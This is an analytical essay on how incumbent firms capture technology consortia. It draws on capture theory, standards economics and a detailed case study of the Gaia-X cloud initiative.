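# How dominant firms capture public-interest technology consortia, and what this means for public AI projects

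## What counts as capture, and how to tell it from ordinary influence

Gaia-X was launched to challenge the hold of non-European companies on Europe's cloud computing, but it has admitted those same companies. *European ambitions captured by American clouds* (2026), a study of the initiative, calls this a paradox. Cloud computing means renting storage and processing power in someone else's data centres. The largest sellers are three American firms, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, known in the industry as hyperscalers.

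Gaia-X is one case of a wider pattern. Governments and civic groups set up a consortium, an organisation in which firms, public bodies and others build or govern a shared technology. Incumbents, the firms that already hold a strong position in the market concerned, often join and sometimes change what the consortium does. Capture occurs when incumbents cause a lasting shift in a project away from its public purpose and towards their own interests. Membership alone does not amount to capture, and neither does a rule that a large member likes.

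### The kinds of consortium

Consortia produce different things. An industry association produces common positions, guidance and sometimes quality labels. In 2015, Germany's economics ministry started a "Trusted Cloud" programme to persuade smaller firms to use cloud services. An association of the same name grew out of it, with members including the trade bodies Bitkom and eco (Autolitano and Pawlowska, *Europe's Quest for Digital Sovereignty*, 2021). A standards body writes technical rules, usually through committees of volunteers whose employers pay them. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers had more than 400 codes and standards by 1982, according to a US Supreme Court opinion reproduced on FindLaw.

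A state-backed cloud produces a running service. Germany's Bundescloud, for example, the central platform for the federal government's own computing, went into operation in 2017. A public-private partnership combines state money with private firms' skills to build something. France tried this from 2010 with Andromède, a plan for a large national data centre with a public budget of €150 million.

A consortium's product determines where influence would show. Influence would show in the wording of a rule at a standards body, and in the contract and who holds the money in a partnership.

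### An idea about regulators

Capture began as an idea about government agencies. In an 1892 letter that scholars still quote, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railroads' new regulator. Olney wrote that the commission would take the railroads' view more and more as it grew older, and that meanwhile it would serve as "a sort of barrier" between the companies and the people.

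In 1971, the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, and the regulation works mainly for the industry's benefit. He listed four things an industry may want from the state: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products, and help in fixing prices. Industries often prefer control over entry to a subsidy, because every new firm would claim a share of the subsidy. The public tolerates this because each person loses little, and finding out and objecting would take a lot of time and effort.

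Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railroads. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where the average rail haul was long. The length of rail hauls mattered because trucks competed with railroads mostly over short distances. For four-wheel trucks, these three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits among 48 states. Although Stigler's article is now closely associated with capture, it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

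The weakness in Stigler's argument was that he deduced a law's true purpose from its effects, and so assumed that whoever gained was the intended winner. Nearly every rule makes somebody better off, so an investigator who looks for winners will always find some. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, made this their main criticism of four decades of research. Under their much narrower definition, regulation is captured only if it moves, consistently or repeatedly, away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and the industry intended this and acted to cause it. An industry's gain is not enough to prove capture, since drift inside the agency, coincidence or a mistake could have produced it.

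A radio dispute shows how much difference the stricter standard makes. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission declined to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, and later writers treated the decision as a textbook case of established stations shutting out competitors. Historians who went back to the record found that it contradicted this account, according to *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Wallach's review of the Carpenter and Moss volume. Radio engineers feared interference, and manufacturers feared that existing sets would become obsolete. Broadcasters were split, and some were among the strongest supporters of a wider band.

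### Bodies that cannot compel anyone

Stigler's theory rests on a resource that only the state has, "the power to coerce". A voluntary consortium lacks this power, so it cannot tax or ban a product or make a hospital buy one. On a strict reading of the theory, a consortium would have nothing worth capturing.

The National Fire Protection Association, a private American body, revises its electrical code every three years. In 1980 a maker of plastic conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls, asked the association to approve plastic alongside steel. An expert panel agreed, so the proposal needed only a simple majority at the annual meeting. The country's largest producer of steel conduit and its allies then recruited 230 people, including a sales director's wife, to join the association and vote no. They paid over $100,000 in fees and expenses, and group leaders directed the voting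 with walkie-talkies and hand signals. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The association's board concluded that the steel firms had circumvented its rules without breaking them.

The code had no legal force, but many state and local governments copied it into law, testing laboratories normally would not list products that fell short of it, and many insurers refused to cover buildings that did not conform. According to the US Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the jury awarded $3.8 million, before tripling, only for the sales that plastic conduit lost because the market followed the code, and nothing for harm caused by governments adopting it as law. A consortium can therefore gain power when buyers, insurers and legislators rely on its standards. American law has since encouraged this reliance, as a 1996 act directs federal agencies to use standards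 from voluntary consensus bodies (Brookings 2016).

Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, proposes that one way to define the public interest is to read it from a regulator's statute. A consortium has no formal power and no statute, so the public interest has to be read from its founding papers, its funding decisions and whatever ministers said at the launch. Its members can also leave, or stay and ignore what it produces. A large firm may therefore get its way without doing anything, because the other members fear losing it.

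Firms may also seek different things from capture. In Stigler's account, they wanted more regulation, to keep rivals out. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive capture", in which firms weaken rules that would cost them money. In a consortium, the nearest equivalent is a standard that comes too late to matter, or one so loose that every existing product already meets it.

### A test in four parts

A claim that incumbents have captured a consortium needs all of the following:

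1. a public purpose, stated beforehand;
2. a measurable shift away from that purpose;
3. action by incumbents that produced the shift;
4. no better rival explanation, such as vague goals, too little money or weak demand.

The first three items adapt the standards of evidence that Carpenter and Moss set for regulators. Measuring the shift is hard because it requires estimating what the body would have done without the pressure. *Corralling Capture* (Engstrom 2013) puts this difficulty at the centre of every capture argument. Founding documents and early drafts of a rule help. The incumbents' motive is almost useless as evidence, because firms send staff to consortia to look after the firm's interests, so the motive is nearly always present. The evidence has to be something traceable, such as a vote, a rewritten draft or a threat to leave.

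The conduit case meets most of these criteria. The association's purpose was to promote fire safety by consensus. The shift came between the panel's approval of the proposal and the final vote, where it would almost certainly have passed easily without the 230 recruits. Concern about safety was a serious rival explanation, since scientists had grounds to worry that burning plastic conduit might give off toxic fumes in tall buildings, and the jury accepted that the steel producer acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic was unsafe. Still, hardly any of the recruits had the technical papers needed to follow the debate, and none of them spoke. It is less clear that the shift lasted, since the association approved plastic for buildings under three storeys in its 1984 code and for all buildings in 1987. The steel firms had packed a meeting and won a decision worth several years of sales,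 but it is doubtful that they had captured the association.

Andromède fails the test at a different point, because the French firms' quarrel changed the project but nothing in Autolitano and Pawlowska's account suggests that the firms gained from its failure. Its public purpose was to build up French suppliers who could compete with American ones. The firms could not agree, and the state ended up paying €75 million each for two competing ventures, Cloudwatt, backed by Orange and Thales, and Numergy, backed by the telecoms company SFR and the IT group Bull. Neither could match Amazon or Microsoft. Autolitano and Pawlowska attribute the failure to a partial understanding of cloud technology and a neglect of what customers wanted.

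As Andromède shows, the incumbents in a project of this kind may be domestic firms, which can capture a consortium just as foreign ones can. Stigler's examples were American industries shaping American rules in their favor, and the steel producer was a dominant domestic firm in a domestic association. A project meant to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers may even give local incumbents an opening, because a rule that can be defended as patriotic for excluding foreign firms can also exclude a new local competitor.

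The test is strict enough that it may miss real cases, as Carpenter and Moss accept. Wallach observes that even they could not name a case that meets their definition beyond dispute; the closest they came was the board that once controlled entry to the American airline business. The test is most likely to miss what the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture, where officials come to see the world as the industry does because they respect its people, deal with them daily and perhaps hope to work with them. This need not involve a vote or a rewritten draft. But Engstrom replies that such influence is hard to distinguish from one side winning an argument, and he seems right that a looser test would count far too much as capture. Wallach adds a political reason for caution, which is that someone who calls an agency captured no longer has to explain what is wrong with its policy. If a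 case fails the test, capture is unproven but may still have occurred.

### Expertise, compromise and failure

According to *Industry Regulatory Capture and Transnational Standard Setting*, regulators bring industry experts into the writing of international standards because products change faster than officials can follow. An outcome that suits the experts' employers may then be the best one available. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011) treats experts with a stake in the outcome as legitimate and valuable when the committee balances the parties and everyone discloses their interests and works in good faith.

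Suppose a health ministry founds a consortium to write a common format for patient records, so that hospitals can switch software suppliers without losing data. The largest supplier then joins.

A supplier's engineers might show that a consortium's draft format would garble drug doses in older records. If an independent laboratory repeats the test and gets the same result, the committee may change the draft. The supplier then gets what it asked for, but this is influence through expertise rather than capture, because the evidence was independently confirmed and hospitals can still switch suppliers.

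Next, the supplier wants six years to convert its systems, and its small rivals want one. They agree on three, with a fixed deadline. This is a compromise because both sides conceded something and the consortium still serves its purpose, even though the delay does the public some harm.

The committee might also finish a good format that no hospital has the budget to install. Five years later, the large supplier has the same market share as before. The supplier benefited from the project's failure but did nothing to cause it.

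Suppose instead that the supplier's employees take over the drafting group and add an extension that only its own software can read. They then persuade the consortium to require the extension for certification. Hospitals that buy certified software then depend on the supplier more than they did before the ministry began. This is capture if the rule stays in force and nobody can point to a technical need for the extension.

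### Strong and weak capture

Capture also comes in degrees, and the right response depends on how strong it is. A weakly captured body still does good on balance, though less than it should. Capture is strong when the public would be better off without the body or with a replacement.

Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, call capture strong if the loss it causes pushes a regulation's net benefit below the minimum that makes it preferable to the alternatives, and weak if it doesn't. If a regulation has benefits of 100 and costs of 60, and the minimum net benefit is 10, it can lose up to 30 to capture and still be worth keeping. If its benefits were only 75, a loss of 6 would be too much. How much capture a project can withstand therefore depends on how far its net benefit exceeds the minimum.

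For a consortium, η deserves the closest look. It represents both what the same money and engineers could have achieved elsewhere and any law or rival project that the consortium's existence holds back. Olney recognized in 1892 that a weak commission served the railroads better than no commission, because it reduced demands for a stronger one.

Moss and Carpenter suspect that weak capture is widespread and strong capture rare. Their evidence comes mostly from American agencies, though, which must publish draft rules for comment and defend their decisions in court. Many consortia have neither duty, so strong capture may not be as rare among them.

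The strength of capture affects the remedy. Engstrom notes that a finding of strong capture points towards abolishing an institution, and a finding of weak capture towards redesigning it. Observers disagree over the same choice for multi-stakeholder initiatives (MSIs), voluntary bodies that set standards for companies' conduct on human rights. After examining 40 of them over a decade, MSI Integrity, which published *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), shifted its own work towards business models that give workers and communities a central place. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic replied in *Rethinking MSIs* that it was too soon to give up on them.

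## Why consortia admit dominant firms, and why those firms join

Even founders who fear capture have a reason to admit incumbents, because a standard that the largest suppliers ignore may never spread beyond the firms that wrote it.

### What a consortium needs from incumbents

Interoperability standards, which let different suppliers' systems work together, get most of their value from the number of people who use them. Farrell and Simcoe (2011) point out in *Four Paths to Compatibility* that standards bodies usually cannot enforce their standards, so a vote in favour works partly as a signal that the members mean to adopt the standard themselves. Buyers have much more reason to trust that signal when the members already serve most of the market than when they are a group of small firms.

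Incumbents also bring money and engineers. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe 2009) quotes a 2002 estimate that a medium-sized or large firm that only used technology spent about $50,000 a year on each standards body it joined, and that firms that contributed technology could spend considerably more. Hewlett-Packard and Sun Microsystems each belonged to more than 150 such bodies in 2003, and IBM reportedly spent $500 million on standards work in 2005. A consortium without members like these has to find staff elsewhere, often in universities and government laboratories.

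Firms left outside can also found a rival consortium. In the contest over high-definition video discs, the Blu-ray and HD-DVD camps each set up their own forum. A committee of the engineers' association IEEE worked for three years on ultra-wideband, a short-range wireless technology. It disbanded because rival factions, each with its own consortium, could not agree. Consortia therefore compete for members. In a model by the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole, a firm takes its technology to the friendliest body whose endorsement will still persuade buyers. A consortium with strict rules may lose its incumbents to one with looser rules, and founders presumably know this when they write the rules.

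### Whether the law requires open membership

Francesco Bonfiglio, the former chief executive of Gaia-X, told the AI Now Institute that competition rules had made open admission necessary. Current European rules do not forbid exclusion, but they make it risky and sometimes costly.

Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty bans agreements between firms that restrict competition, and a consortium that writes standards may well be such an agreement. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on horizontal cooperation (cooperation between competitors), a standards agreement will generally not breach the article if participation is unrestricted, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply with the standard, and everyone can access it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Unrestricted participation means that all competitors in the affected markets can take part in every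 step, including the preparatory work. Voting rights have to follow objective and non-discriminatory procedures.

A consortium that departs from these conditions is not presumed to break competition law, but its members must assess for themselves whether it complies. The Commission considers that shutting firms out of the choice of a standard is likely to restrict competition. Exclusion may be harmless, though, if several standards compete, if the members could not otherwise have agreed on one, or if the restriction is a temporary way to make quick progress and all competitors get a say at the major milestones. Even an agreement that does restrict competition can qualify for an exemption if its benefits are large enough. In assessing this, the Commission accepts limits on participation where open admission would cause "significant inefficiencies", such as long delays.

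The Commission applied similar reasoning in 1986 to the X/Open Group, a group of computer makers with restricted membership. Outsiders could not influence the group's standards, did not gain the know-how that members did, and could not start implementing a standard before the group adopted it. The Commission found that these disadvantages restricted competition but still exempted the group. The group's willingness to release its results as quickly as possible was an essential part of the decision.

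The Commission gives equal access more weight the greater a standard's likely effect on the market. A small public project can therefore probably turn hyperscalers away without much risk, but one meant to reshape Europe's cloud market would find it harder to justify excluding them. Governments can avoid this problem by writing the standards themselves, because the guidelines do not cover standards that a state prepares in the exercise of its public powers. However, a ministry that writes the rules alone loses the help of the incumbents' engineers.

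EU standards policy works more by reward. Under *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), public buyers can refer to a consortium's technical specification in their tenders once it has been officially identified. To qualify, the consortium must have developed the specification through open decision-making accessible to all interested parties in the affected markets. A closed consortium can still publish its specification, but it loses a route into public procurement, where a project of this kind might find its first customers. In the preamble, the EU also calls for the appropriate involvement of all relevant parties, including public authorities and small firms, but this has proved harder to achieve. In its response to a planned revision of the regulation, ECOS (2025), an environmental group that works on standards, noted that an official evaluation had found continuing problems with speed and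 balanced participation.

The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade obliges governments, with some flexibility, to base their regulations on international standards (Wijkström and McDaniels, 2013, *International standards and the WTO TBT Agreement*). A WTO committee has agreed that the bodies writing such standards should open their membership, without discrimination and at every stage of the work, to the "relevant bodies" of at least all WTO members (English text reproduced by the Chinese standards committee SAC/TC 265). This principle protects countries' standards bodies, not individual companies, so it gives Amazon or Microsoft no right to join a consortium. But a consortium open only to Europeans would have a weak claim to be writing international standards, and foreign governments would have less reason to build on its work.

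### What incumbents gain by joining

The disadvantages that the Commission identified for outsiders in the X/Open case correspond to the advantages of membership. Members know about a standard in advance, shape it, and can start building products early. Where products last only a few years, that head start is valuable, and rivals resent it. Farrell and Simcoe quote one participant who described other companies asking, "Why should I endorse something that you're ready to ship".

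A firm that is behind can use its membership to block or delay a standard. Small firms do this too. Ember, a networking start-up, allegedly joined several standards bodies to keep new standards from affecting its core technology. But incumbents have a particular reason to do it. Farrell and Simcoe note in their survey that firms with many existing customers favour designs that preserve or raise switching costs, while new entrants push to lower them.

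Membership can also make compliance cheaper. If a draft standard follows the incumbent's existing product, rivals have to pay to redesign theirs. There is some evidence that participation gives firms this kind of advantage. Fiedler, Larrain and Prufer (2023) cite a finding that a firm's involvement in standard-setting predicted whether it would declare a patent essential to the standard better than the patent's technical merit did. But firms make these declarations themselves, so the finding is far from proving that committees choose worse technology, and Fiedler and colleagues call the evidence mixed.

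Dominant firms also join to gain a reputation for supporting open standards. Nearly everyone in computing claims to support them, but according to Farrell and Simcoe, customers usually mean that they can move to a competing platform, while a platform's owner usually means that other firms can build products on top of it. A hyperscaler can therefore join a consortium, sincerely help outside developers to build on its services, and leave its customers as locked in as before. Sometimes a firm deserves the reputation, as when Xerox researchers used a standards body to give away Ethernet, a technology for connecting computers in an office. By giving up control in this way, a platform's owner can reassure other firms that it will not raise the price once they depend on it.

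### Why small firms stay away

Small firms could have most of these advantages if they took part. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why they often don't. If a decision benefits everyone in a group, including those who did nothing to win it, each member will weigh its own share of the gain against the time and money it would spend. A member with a large share may find it worth acting alone. In a big group where every share is small, perhaps nobody will act, even when the combined gain would far outweigh the time and money needed.

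Suppose a consortium is considering a rule that would let cloud customers switch supplier free of charge. The rule would cost one incumbent €60 million a year and give 100 small firms €1 million each. Following the committees costs any firm €2 million a year. The incumbent attends because it is spending €2 million to protect €60 million. A small firm would be spending €2 million to gain €1 million, so it would not attend even if it were certain to win. As a result, nobody argues for the rule in committee, although the small firms together would gain €40 million a year more than the incumbent would lose.

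The small firms could share one delegate for €20,000 each, a fiftieth of what the rule is worth to each firm, but they will have no delegate if too many refuse to pay. Each has a reason to refuse, because a firm that doesn't pay gets the same benefit as one that does, so it does best if the other 99 cover the bill.

The small firms could still fund a delegate despite free riding. If the delegate were sure to succeed, three firms could split the cost at about €667,000 each and still come out ahead, even though the other 97 would benefit without paying. Uncertainty makes this much harder. If attending gives either side only a one-in-ten chance of changing the result, each small firm's expected gain is €100,000, and more than 20 firms have to contribute before any contributor comes out ahead. At the same odds, the incumbent has an expected €6 million at stake, so it still attends without anyone's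 help. Olson thought that large groups mostly solved the problem through compulsion, or by offering members a separate benefit that outsiders could not get. A government could also pay for the delegate.

This example depends heavily on the price of attendance. At €50,000 a year, which is closer to the 2002 estimate for a single body, a small firm with €1 million at stake should attend if its chance of swinging the decision is better than one in twenty. But the relevant work may be spread over many bodies, as the memberships of Hewlett-Packard and Sun suggest.

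Evidence from real meetings supports Olson, with a complication. Turner and Weninger (2005), in *Meetings with Costly Participation*, studied public meetings that set the rules for a clam fishery on the American east coast. Firms attended more often if they were larger, more influential or closer to the meetings, but also if they wanted extreme policies. Osborne, Rosenthal and Turner (2000), in *Meetings with costly participation*, had predicted that few people would attend such meetings and that those who did would hold extreme positions, probably because people with moderate views can accept most compromises and avoid the trouble of going. An incumbent may therefore still face a few committed opponents, while the firms most likely to be absent are ordinary ones with moderate views.

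Besen and Saloner (1988) observe in *Compatibility Standards and the Market for Telecommunications Services* that even where everyone gains from a standard, the private cost of helping to write it may exceed the private benefit.

### Delay as a bargaining tool

Most standards bodies decide by consensus, which the International Organization for Standardization defines partly as the absence of "sustained opposition" by any important part of the interests concerned. A dominant firm is an important part, so it can often delay a decision by continuing to object.

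Economists have mostly studied a milder conflict, in which every firm wants a common standard but each prefers its own. Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, compared a committee, where firms negotiate before committing themselves, with a market, where one firm moves first and hopes the others follow. The committee was slower but reached a common standard more often, and it did better overall even after they accounted for the delay. A mixture, in which firms negotiate but can also move on their own, did better still.

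Farrell and Simcoe's model, which appeared in its final form in 2012, explains what the delay is for. Two firms each have a proposal, and only the firm itself knows how good its proposal is. Neither can pay the other to give way, and they cannot merge the designs, so each holds out until one concedes. Economists call this a war of attrition. If W is the winner's share of the benefits and L the loser's, the strength of the firms' vested interest is

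v = (W − L) / L

A firm with a better proposal has more to gain from winning, so it waits longer, and in equilibrium the better proposal wins. The price is time. A firm whose proposal has quality q concedes at

t(q) = (v / r) × [log μ − log K(q)]

where r is the rate at which firms discount the future, μ is the average quality of proposals, and K(q) is the part of that average that comes from proposals better than q. K(q) shrinks as q rises, so good proposals hold out longer, and every waiting time is proportional to v.

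Suppose most proposals are modest and a few are excellent, with a lowest quality of 1 and an average of 2 (a Pareto distribution), and firms discount the future at 10% a year. If the winner gets 60% of the benefits and the loser 40%, v is 0.5, and a firm with an average proposal holds out for about three and a half years. If the winner gets two-thirds, v is 1 and the firm holds out for almost seven years. If the split is any more unequal than that, the two firms would do better on average to toss a coin at the start. Farrell and Simcoe also find that a neutral participant with the power to break a deadlock can improve on both waiting and coin-tossing.

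Standards can take years to develop. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes standards for electrical equipment, reported in 1991 that developing one took 87 months on average. At the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical rules, decisions slowed as the internet became commercial and firms had more to lose.

### Where the models do not fit

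In Farrell and Simcoe's model, both firms earn nothing until they agree, and both prefer either proposal to having no standard. But an incumbent with locked-in customers may prefer having no standard to either proposal. In the switching example, each year of delay saves the incumbent €60 million, costs it €2 million in committee expenses, and deprives the small firms of €100 million. The incumbent therefore has no reason to concede, and its willingness to wait is no evidence that its proposal is better. Farrell and Simcoe accept that their result may be optimistic on this point. They mention earlier work suggesting that small firms are often keener than large ones to have a standard, in which case a waiting contest favours the large firms' proposals.

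The model also treats the two firms as equals. Farrell and Simcoe note that there is often another equilibrium, in which one firm never concedes and the other gives up immediately. They suggest this may describe industries where everyone expected a particular firm to set the standard, as with IBM in computers and AT&T in American telecommunications. A committee may therefore agree quickly and amicably because nobody thought it worth opposing the incumbent.

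In *A Game-Theoretic Real Options Approach to the Adoption of Industry Compatibility Standards*, Delaney and Driouchi (2024) drop the assumption that firms are equal and make the payoffs uncertain. They conclude that neither committees nor markets are better in general. A firm that expects to gain more by leading than by following should adopt its own standard immediately, and otherwise it should negotiate. This may explain why a hyperscaler would ignore a committee, but it cannot explain why one would join a committee to stop it, because they also assume that every firm prefers a common standard to none.

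Farrell and Simcoe also leave out customers. They judge the process by what the two firms gain from it, though they acknowledge that the firms want large profits from the standard while users want those profits to be small. Two suppliers might quickly agree on a standard that is bad for all their customers.

Finally, the model rules out compromise, but real committees often escape a deadlock by compromising on the standard itself. When negotiators could not agree on a single protocol for V.42, a modem standard, they included both. The committee behind X.25, an early standard for data networks, included incompatible options to placate firms that already had customers on different systems. As a result, two products can conform to the same standard and still fail to work together. An incumbent that doesn't want customers to switch freely can vote for such a standard and benefit nearly as much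 as it would from delay.

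## Gaia-X, from European cloud project to rule-writing association

Gaia-X let the hyperscalers in early, and its members have argued ever since about whether that ruined the project. Germany's and France's economics ministries announced it in October 2019. In June 2020, ministers Peter Altmaier and Bruno Le Maire presented 22 founding members, eleven from each country. The founders signed the papers for a non-profit association in Brussels that September, according to Deutsche Telekom (2020), and the association formally came into being in January 2021. In March it announced 212 more members. Amazon, Microsoft and Google joined, as did the Chinese firms Huawei and Alibaba.

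### Several projects under one name

The ministers' goals included "guaranteeing data sovereignty, availability, interoperability and portability", as quoted in *Full steam ahead towards a true multi-cloud offering*. Scaleway, a French cloud provider and one of Gaia-X's 22 founders, wrote the piece to explain why it left in November 2021. Portability means that a customer can move data and software between suppliers. Digital sovereignty roughly means that a state or its citizens can control the digital systems they depend on, though people disagree about what this requires.

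These goals suited several different projects. Bonfiglio told the AI Now Institute that some members wanted a European hyperscaler, some wanted an organisation that would lobby for restrictions on American firms, and others wanted a standards body with compulsory rules. The strategy agreed when he became chief executive was to link the services of many European providers in a federation, which could offer a range and geographical coverage that no single one of them could.

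Whether Gaia-X should admit incumbents depends on what it is meant to be. A European hyperscaler would compete with Amazon and have no reason to admit it, and a federation of European providers could also manage without American members. Common rules for the whole cloud market, however, need the hyperscalers' cooperation. Members had joined with different projects in mind, so they had no shared basis for deciding who else should join. Computer Weekly's *Growing pains* reported that the hyperscalers' admission surprised some members, who had thought Gaia-X was meant to be an alternative to the American clouds.

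The founders also had different commercial interests. Three of the French founders, OVH, Outscale and Scaleway, sold cloud services. The German founders were mostly industrial firms such as BMW, which, according to Scaleway, mostly used non-European clouds. A carmaker that rents computing from Amazon wants good terms and the ability to switch providers easily, but it doesn't necessarily want Amazon to lose customers.

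By the end of 2022 the association had settled on rules and software. Its *Media Kit* (2022) described Gaia-X as "not a cloud" and quoted Bonfiglio saying that it was not a market operator but set standards and developed software. Rene Buest, an analyst at Gartner, told Computer Weekly that nobody had ever intended Gaia-X to rival the hyperscalers, although people had at first presented it that way. Clever Cloud, another French member, did see a change of purpose. It feared that the aim of a "European data ecosystem" had become "a data ecosystem in Europe", which could run entirely on American clouds.

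### How influence worked, according to Scaleway

Scaleway's account is the most detailed by a member, and it begins with a dispute over admission. Scaleway told the other founders that it would leave if non-European companies could take part in board decisions, and its representative once used a veto to prevent this. In April 2021 the board had to decide on the first large group of applicants. Scaleway accepted that foreign providers with a strong position in Europe could join, but it wanted criteria to exclude companies partly owned by a foreign government. The board admitted the dominant providers without any limitation.

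Once these firms had joined the technical committees, they "flooded" the other members with proposed requirements and comments, in Scaleway's words, and the European firms could not keep up. A firm can gain influence this way without winning a single vote. For each proposal, the other members have to read it, work out what it would mean for their products and reply before the committee moves on. Suppose a small provider has time to answer ten proposals out of fifty. The committee then discusses the other forty without its objections, and the draft may end up favouring the firms that wrote those proposals, even if each one was reasonable on its own.

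Scaleway said Gaia-X involved about 100 meetings a month. The company had about 400 employees, and five or six of its engineers worked on Gaia-X, according to InCyber's *Scaleway slams the door on Gaia-X*. Split among six people, 100 meetings come to about 17 each, or nearly one every working day, not counting time spent reading documents. If an engineer costs €100,000 a year, Scaleway was spending at least €500,000 a year on one association, a sum that would be negligible for Amazon. This is roughly ten times the 2002 estimate of what a firm that only used the technology spent on a standards body.

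The number of meetings is weaker evidence against the hyperscalers than the number of proposals, because an association with 310 members and several committees will hold many meetings whoever belongs to it. Buest thought this complexity was one of the main difficulties in any project that combines so many organisations with government agencies. Scaleway's president, Arnaud de Bermingham, blamed the dominant firms, which he said largely controlled the working groups and made everything slow or complicated. If he was right, the slowness would have helped the incumbents. Scaleway also accused European groups such as Atos and Capgemini of supporting the dominant firms.

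The members also elected a new board in June 2021, choosing 26 directors from 64 candidates, according to Deutsche Telekom's *Maximillian Ahrens becomes Chairman of Board of Directors*. They did not elect Scaleway, Outscale or the Italian provider Aruba, which left OVH as the only cloud provider on the board. Four telecoms operators won seats, as did three trade associations that had non-European members: the cloud providers' group CISPE and the technology lobbies DigitalEurope and Bitkom. Scaleway complained that these non-European members now had direct access to Gaia-X's political leadership, and that the board included no small firms, software companies or open-source companies.

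Scaleway's most specific complaint was about the draft text for Gaia-X's planned labels, which would rate cloud services at three levels. For the strictest level, Gaia-X promised "European control" and "a strong degree of control over vendor lock-in". Scaleway objected that nobody had defined European control, and that controlling lock-in did not necessarily mean reducing it. The draft also required the highest level of a planned EU security certificate. Scaleway found it odd that some non-European firms accepted this requirement in Gaia-X while fiercely opposing an ambitious version of the certificate, and it wondered whether they were counting on the certificate to fail.

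According to Scaleway, the association had also left out egress fees, which cloud companies charge customers for moving their data out. A provider that uses open formats and publishes every interface can still use these fees to make leaving too expensive. Another association, SWIPO, had written voluntary codes of conduct on switching providers, but Google and Microsoft had not signed up any of their services, and Amazon had signed up three. Scaleway therefore had little faith in voluntary promises on the subject. Gaia-X's 2022 rules nevertheless accepted existing schemes, including the SWIPO codes, as proof that a service met Gaia-X's requirements.

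Finally, Scaleway thought membership improved the reputation of the firms that Gaia-X had been founded to reduce dependence on. It had warned that foreign firms would present themselves as contributors to European digital sovereignty. In November 2021 it noted that Gaia-X had just advertised Huawei's contribution on Twitter, and it was unhappy with the sponsors of the association's annual summit. Its chief executive, Yann Lechelle, told Computer Weekly that American and Chinese businesses largely influenced and financed the association.

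Scaleway is an interested party. It competes with the hyperscalers, it left five months after losing its board seat, and it advertises its multi-cloud products in the article where it explains its departure. Its description of the board is easy to check, and its criticism of the draft label is based on quoted text. Its central accusation, that a few firms overwhelmed the committees with proposals, is much harder to assess, because Scaleway did not publish a count of the proposals or an example of a requirement they changed.

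### Whether the hyperscalers sat on the board

InCyber was almost certainly wrong to report in 2021 that the American and Chinese companies had seats on the board but no votes. Gaia-X (2025) explained that its articles of association bar some members from the board of directors, and that it was setting up a General Advisory Board to give them a voice. The advisory board began with Japan, Korea, Switzerland, Norway and Canada, so the restriction seems to apply even to close neighbours of the EU. None of the 26 directors elected in June 2025 came from a hyperscaler.

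That announcement describes the rules in 2025, but testimony from 2021 suggests the same was true then. Scaleway complained that trade associations gave foreign firms access to the board, which it would have had little reason to do if those firms already had their own seats. Lechelle also said that Scaleway had defended "a strictly European governance" and that the foreign firms' influence was mostly indirect and bypassed the by-laws.

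The restriction probably mattered less than its supporters had hoped. The board approves new versions of the main documents, but the committees do the detailed work. According to Gaia-X's *Who are we?*, the Technical Committee decides on the technical architecture, and the Policy Rules Committee endorses the rules that participants must follow. Hyperscalers could join the technical committees, and they belonged to the general assembly of all members, which elects the board. Scaleway's veto therefore kept hyperscalers out of the final approval of documents, but they could still help write the drafts.

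The board elected in 2025 addresses some of Scaleway's complaints. It includes two open-source foundations, Eclipse and FIWARE, small data-sharing firms such as deltaDAO, and five research institutes. But OVHcloud (formerly OVH) is still the only specialist cloud provider, and DigitalEurope and Bitkom still have seats, although CISPE does not. No ministry is on the board. The governments that launched the project have their own advisory board, which elected a German official as its chair in April 2026, but the members make the decisions, so ministers can only object if the members' interests move away from the ministers' original purpose.

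### What Gaia-X's own leaders said

When Scaleway left, Bonfiglio defended the association's policy, telling Computer Weekly that its rules were open, inclusive and transparent and that it would not discriminate among its members. He was more critical after leaving the job. He still believed the association had been right to admit the foreign firms, because Europe should try to beat its competitors with something new instead of excluding them. But he told the AI Now Institute that the mistake was "allowing external and internal lobbies to remove or dilute requirements" and losing sight of the federated cloud.

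Bonfiglio's statement is the best evidence that Scaleway's account is at least partly true, because he disagreed with Scaleway about admission and saw the work as head of the association. But his position also gave him a reason to blame lobbies rather than management. He did not say which requirements disappeared or who had asked for their removal, and his phrase could refer to European trade associations as easily as to Microsoft.

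Bonfiglio also gave explanations that have little to do with incumbents. He said politicians told industry how to do things when they should have said only what needed doing. The European Commission supported Gaia-X but never defined digital sovereignty, and it could not make Gaia-X's rules compulsory because Gaia-X was a private association. He also complained that European competition law opens anything built with taxpayers' money to everyone, including the American firms. If he could start again, he would separate the writing of standards from a company that sells services.

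His successor, Ulrich Ahle, who came from the open-source foundation FIWARE, judged Gaia-X by a different standard. After the 2025 board election, he described its work as providing standards and open-source software for a "universal Trust Framework", and did not mention a European cloud. In an October 2026 interview with El Español, *Ulrich Ahle (Gaia-X)* (2026), he argued that Europe could no longer be content with paying for pilot projects, and that data spaces had to survive once the public money ran out. In a data space, organisations, often from a single industry, share data under agreed rules. Ahle also pointed to the project's expansion to Japan, Korea, Brazil and Canada. This expansion is a success if Gaia-X was always meant to write rules for others to use, but it is mostly irrelevant to a founder who wanted European providers to win back customers.

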